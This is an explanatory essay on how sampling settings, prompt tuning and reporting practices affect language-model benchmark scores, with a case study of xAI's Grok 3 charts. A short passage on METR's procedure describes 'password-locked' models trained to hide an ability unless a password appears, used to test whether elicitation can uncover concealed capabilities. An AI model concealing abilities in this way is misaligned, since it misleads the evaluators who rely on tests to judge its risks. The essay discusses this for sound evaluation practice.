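Controlled studies of temperature or direct answering now need models with published weights. Researchers can run these models on their own machines, where they can set the temperature and the seed, write the start of the answer and read the token probabilities. They have less control when a company hosts the same model for them. When two companies hosted DeepSeek-V3.2 in the essay test, the average marks differed by about 2 points out of 100.

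Results from open models do not necessarily apply to commercial ones. High temperatures had very different effects on the LiveCodeBench results of even two open models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B. A study of either would be a poor basis for predicting how Claude Fable 5.2 would perform at a temperature that Anthropic doesn't allow.

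## Choosing settings and comparing models fairly

An evaluator comparing two models can reasonably use the same settings for both, use the settings each developer recommends, or tune the settings for each model within an equal budget. Each policy measures something different, and which model ranks higher can depend on the policy the evaluator picks.

### The same settings for every model

An evaluator who gives every model the same prompts, temperature and output limit measures how well each one does under those settings. This suits a company that has already written the prompt for its customer-service program and only needs to choose a model. It also suits researchers who test one model at several stages of training, because they want only the model to change.

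Stanford's HELM project applied this policy on a large scale. When Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced it in 2022, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. The team raised that share to 96.0% by running 30 models under standardised conditions. A fixed protocol prevents evaluators from choosing a prompt that favours one model, and lets them add a new model without rerunning the old ones.

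But identical settings can still put some models at a disadvantage. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had 11 open models extract structured data from the same prompt, first with a limit of 1,500 output tokens and then with 8,000. Eight of them failed with the lower limit and succeeded with the higher one. Of the three that succeeded both times, two wrote no reasoning before answering. An evaluator who gave every model 1,500 tokens would have learned mostly which ones needed more tokens. One of the eight also took 77.7 seconds to answer, so the 60-second time limit in Sarkar's original program would have discarded its answer even with enough tokens.

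Demonstrations can have a similar effect. Yandex's three base models tied on LiveCodeBench under a procedure with one demonstration but were far apart under a procedure with none, even though each procedure was the same for all three models.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI addressed one such problem in OLMES, a 2024 standard for ten multiple-choice tests. OLMES prescribes the demonstrations, the prompt format and the correction for answer length. But small base models often cannot use answer letters, and do better when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Evaluators therefore score every model both by answer letter and by full answer text, and keep the higher score. This applies the same rule to all models, though the format that produces the final score may differ between them.

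Fixed protocols also become outdated. The usual worked solutions can lower the scores of reasoning models, and a program that always sends a temperature of 0 no longer runs on Claude Opus 5. Updating the protocol solves these problems, but the new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but choosing how far to standardise prompts and sampling based on the purpose of the evaluation. Grading one model leniently and another strictly would make any comparison meaningless, whereas a fair comparison may require different prompts for different models.

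### The settings each developer recommends

Testing a model with its developer's recommended settings measures roughly what customers get if they follow those recommendations. It also avoids settings the developer warns against, such as a low temperature for Gemini 3. But many users never change a setting, and for them the default is a better guide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort unless the user asks for more, so a score at maximum effort would overstate what most users see.

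This policy favours developers who have put the most work into their recommendations, and those who recommend expensive settings. If one company recommends high effort and another medium, part of the accuracy gap between their models comes from extra computation that the customer pays for. The evaluator should compare the cost per question as well as the accuracy. A developer may also have chosen its settings because they worked well on the public benchmark the evaluator is using, in which case the advantage may shrink on new questions.

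### Settings tuned for each model

To measure how well models can perform, an evaluator has to look for settings that suit each one. Tuning keeps a poorly suited prompt from lowering a model's score, but the comparison is fair only if every model gets a similar amount of tuning. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training. An evaluator who tuned only one of two models could easily reverse their ranking.

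"Equal budget" can mean several things, and the winner can depend on which one is used. Suppose model A costs ten cents per answer and is right 80% of the time. Model B costs one cent per answer and is right 72% of the time with one answer, or 83% with a vote among ten. A wins if both models get one answer per question, but B wins if both get ten cents per question. Trying an equal number of prompts on each model would favour the one the evaluator already knows well, because the evaluator's first few prompts for it will be better.

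In a risk assessment, a realistic budget matters more than giving every model the same one. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A test of what an amateur could do with a model needs much less tuning than a test of what a well-funded group could do.

### Why the best of several settings looks too good

Tuning on the test questions produces scores that are too high, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% with each of eight prompts, and an evaluator tries all eight on a test with 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points, so some prompts will score above 70% by luck and others below. If the eight scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, or about 74.6%. On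 new questions, the prompt with that score would still average 70%.

The bias is smaller in practice because, as in a paired comparison, all eight prompts face the same questions. Only the errors that differ between prompts add to the bias:

bias ≈ a × SE × √(1 − r)

Here a is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution, SE is the standard error of one score, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two scores. For 200 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the bias in points is:

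| Settings tried | Independent errors (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores reduces the part of the bias that comes from prediction noise. It does not help if a prompt really suits these 200 questions but not others of the same kind.

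A team that tries 16 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's can give its own model a lead of several points without improving the model. If both models get 16 tries, their best scores are inflated by similar amounts, which mostly cancel when the scores are compared. They cancel less well when one model is more sensitive to the prompt, because its errors are less correlated across prompts and its best score is therefore more inflated. OLMES's choice between two formats also inflates scores, but only by at most 0.8 points for a model that is equally good at both and scores about 70% on 1,000 questions.

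### An elicitation experiment step by step

Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on some questions and reporting the score on others. The Network calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. Its guide, published in July 2026, covers how to divide the questions and what to record. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST had released for comment in January. AISI's checklist adds a baseline and a pilot study, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has proposed a rule for when to stop. Combined, their advice gives this procedure:

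1. Write down the purpose and the planned analysis before testing starts, and have colleagues approve them. The Network considers this practice, called preregistration, the best approach for AI evaluations.
2. Divide the questions into three sets that do not overlap. The Network suggests an exploratory set of about two to five questions, a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the questions, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20 to 30%. Nobody looks at the evaluation set during tuning.
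3. Try the exploratory questions and read the answers. The Network also recommends using this set to check that results are broadly in line with published scores, since a provider may be running a faulty or compressed version of the model.
4. Measure a baseline on the tuning set, for example with the default settings and a plain prompt.
5. Try changes on the tuning set, such as clearer instructions, a different answer format or more reasoning effort. Record what changed, why, and how the score responded. AISI's researchers also report changes that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them.
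6. Stop when the rule chosen in advance says so.
7. Run the evaluation set once with the final settings. Running the baseline settings on it as well shows how much of the gain is real.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and uses 5 for exploration, 745 for tuning and 250 for the final evaluation. The baseline scores 62% on the tuning set, and after several changes the best settings reach 73%. On the evaluation set, the baseline scores 61% and the final settings score 70%. The evaluator reports a score of 70% and an estimated gain of nine points, instead of the eleven measured on the tuning set.

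The drawback is that the final score is based on fewer questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so an evaluation set of the suggested size has 40 to 59. At 70% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 6.0 to 7.2 points, compared with 3.3 points for the whole test. On AIME, the evaluation set would have six to nine problems. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

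When the test is small, the evaluator can tune on similar questions from elsewhere, such as past AIME papers if the model has not memorised them, and keep the whole test for the final run. Another option is to split the test into five parts, tune on four, score the model on the remaining one, and repeat until every part has been scored. This uses all the questions, but the best settings may differ between rounds, in which case the result measures the tuning procedure rather than any one setup.

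### Which failures to fix, and when to stop

METR (2024) bases its stopping rule on why an agent fails. It separates three causes:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For instance, the program may have cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
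- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that might cause trouble on other tasks. An agent that checks every step and runs out of tokens could work faster, but it might then make more mistakes elsewhere.

Evaluators first fix or work around all spurious failures on the tuning tasks. They can stop tuning once they have also addressed every major type of failure, or once they have addressed the five most important causes and new types of failure appear in their place. They then move to the final tasks. If the agent scores much lower there, the settings may fit the tuning tasks too closely, and METR suggests checking whether a less specialised version of the agent does better.

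METR also lets evaluators correct spurious failures in the final run by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the task as a success. This makes sense when the aim is to measure what a determined user could achieve, because such a user would also fix an obvious fault. But it can bias a comparison between models, because only failures get a second chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and evaluators wrongly judge a quarter of its failures to be spurious. Rerunning those tasks would add 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.60, or six percentage points, to its score without any improvement in the agent. An outside reviewer can catch some of these errors by reading the transcripts, but METR's suggested review focuses on runs that counted as failures, because METR mainly worries that a developer might understate what a model can do.

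METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a well-known model first, and possibly on a "password-locked" one, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators cannot recover an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust the procedure on a new model. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them, so the stopping rule is a sensible but untested convention.

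The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets expectations for developers of the most powerful models. Under Appendix 3 of its safety chapter, as the Network summarises it, model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For settings, this means that a low score should not come from a faulty output limit, the results should carry over to real use, and someone else should be able to reproduce them. Companies that sign the code also commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and takes account of what people misusing a model could realistically do. A developer that ran a dangerous-capability test once with a plain prompt would therefore fall short of that commitment, even if it used the same prompt for every model.

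### When the order of the models changes

Even good settings may not produce a stable ranking. Qwen2-7B beat Yi-1.5-9B on GSM8K with greedy decoding but lost by nine points at a temperature of 1, and Gemini Ultra overtook GPT-4 on MMLU only with routed voting. Sarkar found that a ranking can change even when the settings and the models' outputs stay the same.

Sarkar ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted a list of rules and conditions when given the same prompt again, then redrew the set of prompts 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking. The least consistent model could be identified from the data, but the most consistent could not. The last model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, and the seventh kept its place in 86%. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27 to 48%. The first-place model had completed only three prompts, compared with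 22 for the runner-up.

Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing, and Sarkar had to decide which to keep. Two reasonable rules were to prefer the round with the larger budget and to prefer the earliest. Switching from the first rule to the second changed the results of four of the eight models and the rank of three, one of which moved from sixth to fourth. The share of cases in which a model returned exactly the same items every time also fell, from 28% to 20%.

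This small study measured consistency, not accuracy, so the size of these changes is weak evidence about MMLU or GPQA. But the method applies to any ranking. An evaluator can recalculate the ranking with different questions, different reasonable settings and different rules for handling repeated or missing runs, and claim a lead only if it holds each time. If the order of two models keeps changing, the test does not show which is better.

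It is best to do this while the models are still available. Four of Sarkar's eight models disappeared from the service within ten weeks of the measurements, so no one could later try a fairer output limit on them.

### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 and its smaller version, Grok 3 mini, with charts that put them ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini on that year's AIME. The main figure in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) was 93.3% for Grok 3. The post stated that this was a "cons@64" score, a majority vote among 64 answers per problem. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had set such scores beside a score of 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort, which did not come from a 64-answer vote. Data Phoenix's *the recently launched grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* also gives the single-answer scores for xAI's models:

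| Model | One answer (pass@1) | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, with reasoning | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini, with reasoning | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | – |

When each model gave only one answer, o3-mini scored higher than both. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared only OpenAI's own models. His complaint about common practice was fair, but it doesn't justify the comparison with o3-mini.

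The table lacks o3-mini's score with 64 answers, so it doesn't show which model did best in that setting. Voting removed about half of Grok 3 mini's errors and 70% of Grok 3's. If it had removed a similar share of o3-mini's errors, o3-mini would have scored between 93% and 96%, matching or beating Grok 3. But voting might have helped o3-mini less, since it may have made its remaining mistakes every time.

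The choice of score also reversed the order of xAI's models. Grok 3 mini was almost five points ahead of Grok 3 with one answer, but Grok 3 was 2.5 points ahead with a vote. On a 30-problem test, each of these gaps is about one problem, and Grok 3's lead over o3-mini in the disputed comparison is two. Matching the number of answers would have made the chart fairer, but the test was too small to give a firm ranking.

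Even the single-answer scores may come from models using different amounts of computation. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that xAI's reasoning models used a large but unspecified amount, while OpenAI's o3-mini ran at its "high" setting. Without token counts, nobody outside the companies could tell how much reasoning each answer took.

A similar problem came up with xAI's next model, Grok 4. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a review that xAI commissioned from Epoch AI, called some of the launch charts misleading, partly because they included scores on AIME and another competition for which the model could run Python programs. Human contestants work by hand, and a program can solve some problems by checking every case, even though they are meant to require an argument. The reviewer did not think this undermined the overall conclusion about Grok 4's mathematical ability.

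## What an evaluation report should disclose

Critics could challenge the Grok 3 chart because xAI had disclosed the 64-answer vote, but could not check how much reasoning went into each answer. Several groups have written standards for evaluation reports. These standards are clear about some settings that change scores, such as the model version, but hardly mention others.

### What the standards ask for

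NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations from start to finish, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. It is voluntary guidance, written mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. Comments closed on March 31, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft in its July guide. That guide does not cover how to interpret results.

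In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for the model reports, or system cards, that developers publish with new models. The checklist covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The group consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template that developers can fill in.

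*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), gives guidance for evaluations of any kind. It is part of a series by members of the Network.

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) lists the minimum that a software engineering study should report. The table compares this list with the STREAM checklist and the Canadian guidance. A dash means that the source does not name that item.

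| Item | STREAM checklist | Canadian guidance | SafeLLM4SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Version | Name, version and provider |
| Date of the run | – | – | Date and time |
| Prompt | Elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail" | System and user prompts | Exact prompts |
| Demonstrations | – | – | – |
| Temperature | – | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning effort and output limit | – | Only as "any other settings" | Only as "other inference parameters" |
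| Number of runs | Yes | – | Yes, with the rule for stopping |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals and variation between runs |
| Grading | Scoring method and any grading model | Scoring method or code, and the grader's prompt and version | Procedure, tests and software versions |
| Cut-off or failed outputs | – | – | – |
| Other settings tried | Results under alternative conditions | – | – |
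| Tokens used | – | – | Yes, with the cost if available |

All three lists include the model version, some account of the prompt and a measure of uncertainty. None mentions demonstrations or cut-off outputs, and they cover reasoning effort only in broad phrases. Such phrases leave the person writing the report to decide which settings to disclose, and that person may not realise that a setting matters. In Sarkar's test, an output limit of 1,500 tokens made eight of eleven models fail, yet a report could satisfy the wording of all three lists without mentioning such a limit.

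Some items appear on only one list because the lists have different purposes. McCaslin and colleagues ask which safety measures were active during the test, since a model that refuses dangerous questions will score low even if it could answer them correctly. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Ortin asks for the date and time because a company can change a commercial model without renaming it.

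In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to publish more. Their eight guidelines, last revised in June 2026, distinguish what a study must do from what it should do. They cover model versions and configurations, prompt design, and session traces, which are logs of the model's inputs and outputs. They also recommend testing an open model alongside any commercial one, so that other researchers can still rerun part of the study if the commercial model becomes unavailable.

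ISED says almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may be no better. A report that compares two models should give an interval for the difference between their scores, as Ortin recommends, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. With 1,000 questions, for example, scores of 83% and 87% have intervals of about 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, which overlap slightly, but the four-point difference is significant.

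### How far published reports meet them

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to check the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the evaluations, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each STREAM criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

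| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented evaluations | 5 of 19 |

Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which included a full description of how the developer had elicited the model's answers, so readers did not have everything they would need to reproduce the scores.

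In one example from the comparison, OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct option, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. A ceiling at 59% would be surprisingly low, and the two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format, but it could not have warned readers that this differed from SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the report.

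These results probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. All three had helped write STREAM, so they judged the reports by their own view of what matters. The developers published their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison does not show how they responded to it.

Academic studies have similar gaps. Baltes and colleagues describe a review of 85 software-engineering papers about language models, 18 of which used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Missing settings are probably not the only reason, since commercial models also change. A second review found at least one pitfall specific to language models in each of 72 security and software-engineering papers.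 The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls it found.

A report should also explain its error bars. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July by British and American government testers, charts how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The caption identifies the error bars as 95% confidence intervals but does not give the number of attempts per task or state whether the intervals apply only to the tasks in the test. A reader who sees only the chart therefore can't tell how much the result would change with different tasks.

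Ortin does answer those questions for his own demonstration, which he ran in September. He compared gemini-3.1-flash-lite with qwen2.5-coder:7b on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval at a temperature of 2.0, chosen to make the variation easier to see. Gemini solved 93.35% on average over 30 complete runs, with an interval from 92.94% to 93.76%. Qwen solved 82.38% over 67 runs. The record also includes the date, the software versions, the token count and the fact that no random seed was available.

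Ortin explains that the interval covers only repeated runs on these 164 problems. A 95% interval for new problems of the same kind would be roughly 93.4% plus or minus 3.2 points, nearly eight times as wide as the published one. This estimate is based on the 1.1-point variation between Gemini's runs and the data noise of about 1.6 points implied by its average score on a test of this size. Gemini led by 11 points, so the wider interval does not change the result here, but it could easily change the result of a closer comparison.

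Ortin's results table lists temperature as the only inference setting, although under his own standard, reports should also include other settings that may affect the answers. The table leaves out the output limit, the reasoning level and top-p, and top-p matters a great deal at a temperature of 2.0.

### A sample record

The following record describes a fictional evaluation of Larch 2, a reasoning model from an invented company, Northfield. It includes the items in the standards and the settings they leave out.

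| Entry | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often someone who asks a school mathematics question once will get a correct answer |
| Evaluator | An independent laboratory, to which Northfield gave free access |
| Model and date | larch-2-2026-10-14, through Northfield's own service, November 3 to 5, 2026 |
| Questions | FieldMath 1.2: N = 400 for the final score, and 200 others for choosing the settings |
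| Instruction | "Solve the problem. End with ANSWER: and a whole number." No system prompt |
| Demonstrations | m = 1, the same for every question: "Pens come in packs of 6. How many pens are in 7 packs? 6 × 7 = 42. ANSWER: 42" |
| Reasoning | Medium effort, which is also the default. Average of 1,850 reasoning tokens per answer |
| Output limit | 16,000 tokens, including reasoning |
| Sampling | Provider default. Northfield lists this as a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, and its service rejects other values. No seed available |
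| Completions | n = 4 per question, 1,600 in all |
| Combination | Average share of correct answers (pass@1), with no vote |
| Extraction rule | Take the whole number after the last "ANSWER:" and ignore commas. If there is none, the answer is wrong |
| Failed requests | 12 requests returned server errors, and the program sent them again |
| Truncations and unreadable answers | 24 completions reached the output limit and 8 had no readable answer. All 32 count as wrong |
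| Score | 1,184 of 1,600 correct, or 74.0% |
| Standard error | 1.9 points for new questions of this kind, 0.6 points for these 400 questions alone |
| Other settings tried | On the 200 tuning questions, with one answer each: final settings 75.0%, no demonstration 72.0%, low effort 66.0%, high effort 77.5%. The laboratory abandoned a limit of 4,000 tokens after 20 questions because it cut off 3 answers |
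| Resources | 3.2 million output tokens, at a cost of $32 |
| Log | One row per completion, with the question number, extracted answer, verdict, token count and reason for stopping |

A reader can use the entry on truncations to check how much the output limit mattered. If all 24 cut-off answers had been correct, the score would have been 75.5%, so a higher limit could have added at most 1.5 points. If the laboratory had excluded those completions, it would have reported 75.1%. Both figures are close to 74.0%, but a reader could not work that out from the score alone.

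The entry on other settings shows that 74.0% may not be the best Larch 2 can do. With high effort, the model answered five more of the 200 tuning questions correctly than with medium effort, though that difference could be chance. The laboratory kept medium effort because it wanted to measure ordinary use. Without this entry, a reader could not tell whether the laboratory had tried four setups or had tried forty and published the highest score. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

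The record gives the temperature value because the provider may later change its default. It also states that the value was the provider's default, because "temperature 1.0" alone would wrongly suggest that the laboratory chose it.

The log lets other people calculate scores that the laboratory did not report, such as pass@4 or the result of a vote among the four answers. They could also compare Larch 2 question by question with a model they test themselves. Anyone could have compared Grok 3 and o3-mini under the same scoring rule if such logs had been available for both.

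A report on an agent evaluation would also need to list details such as the agent's tools, its time limit and the number of steps it may take. ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more, but warns that templates have to be flexible enough for such differences.

### Test questions that have to stay secret

Publishing a test can ruin it, because developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or not. ISED therefore advises evaluators to keep part of every dataset private, so that they can compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. If the two parts are equally difficult and a model scores 88% on the public part and 71% on the private part, it was probably trained on the public questions. ISED thinks the private part has to be large, since developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, but evaluators still debate how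 large.

An evaluator can publish nearly everything in the sample record even if the test is private. The temperature, token limit and number of completions reveal nothing about the questions, and the demonstrations need not either if they come from outside the test. Publishing one example question, which STREAM also calls for, gives readers an idea of the content and exposes only one item.

A complete log contains the questions and often the answers. The evaluator can publish a version without that text, like the one in the sample record, and give the full version to a trusted reviewer. If the evaluator also publishes a cryptographic hash of the full log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, the reviewer can later confirm that their copy is the original.

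### Methods that could help someone cause harm

Disclosing an elicitation method is harder to defend when the method is dangerous. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen would be as useful to a criminal as to a reviewer. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides information about biological safety tests into three tiers. The public gets the general method, the main findings and the full methods for public benchmarks. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, also get detailed methods. Only the few organisations that need them get private datasets and information about a model's specific weaknesses.

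The Forum puts elicitation details in the middle tier, but acknowledges that many experts want them public. The case for publication is strongest when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because readers cannot judge the low score behind that claim without knowing how hard the testers tried to get a high one. But publishing the method may also draw attention to a dangerous ability and help people use it.

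Evaluators can resolve much of this disagreement by deciding separately whether to disclose each setting, instead of keeping all "elicitation" secret. Disclosing the number of attempts, the effort level and the standard error would help an attacker very little. The danger comes mostly from disclosing particular prompts, extra training and the tools built around the model. Even for these, the Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent or the general approach. Its tiers also leave a loophole, because a developer that uses a special prompt on a public benchmark could call it part of the benchmark's method and publish it, or call it an enhancement of the model and withhold it.

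McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that must stay secret to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements as meeting a criterion. This is a reasonable compromise, though readers must trust the reviewer. The statement is more useful if it specifies what the reviewer saw, and if the reviewer discloses any ties to the developer, as ISED asks of evaluators.

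### The cost of reporting

An evaluation program needs the prompt, the token limit and the number of completions to run, so it can save them automatically. A person has to spend time describing the purpose of the test and the settings that did not work. Developers often write their reports under commercial deadlines, so they may see a long checklist as a delay. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard saves some of the time spent on reporting, because staff no longer have to decide from scratch what to include.

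None of these disclosures requires more runs. An evaluator who collects only one answer per question can report n = 1 and a standard error that reflects the single sample.

Evaluators who want repeated runs can limit the number by deciding in advance how precise the result has to be. Ortin's method starts with a minimum number of runs and continues until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. In his demonstration, the two models had to generate 15,908 programs in total, compared with 32,800 under a fixed rule of 100 runs per model. The report should also state the stopping rule, because a test that stops as soon as its interval looks narrow may stop when the results agree only by chance.
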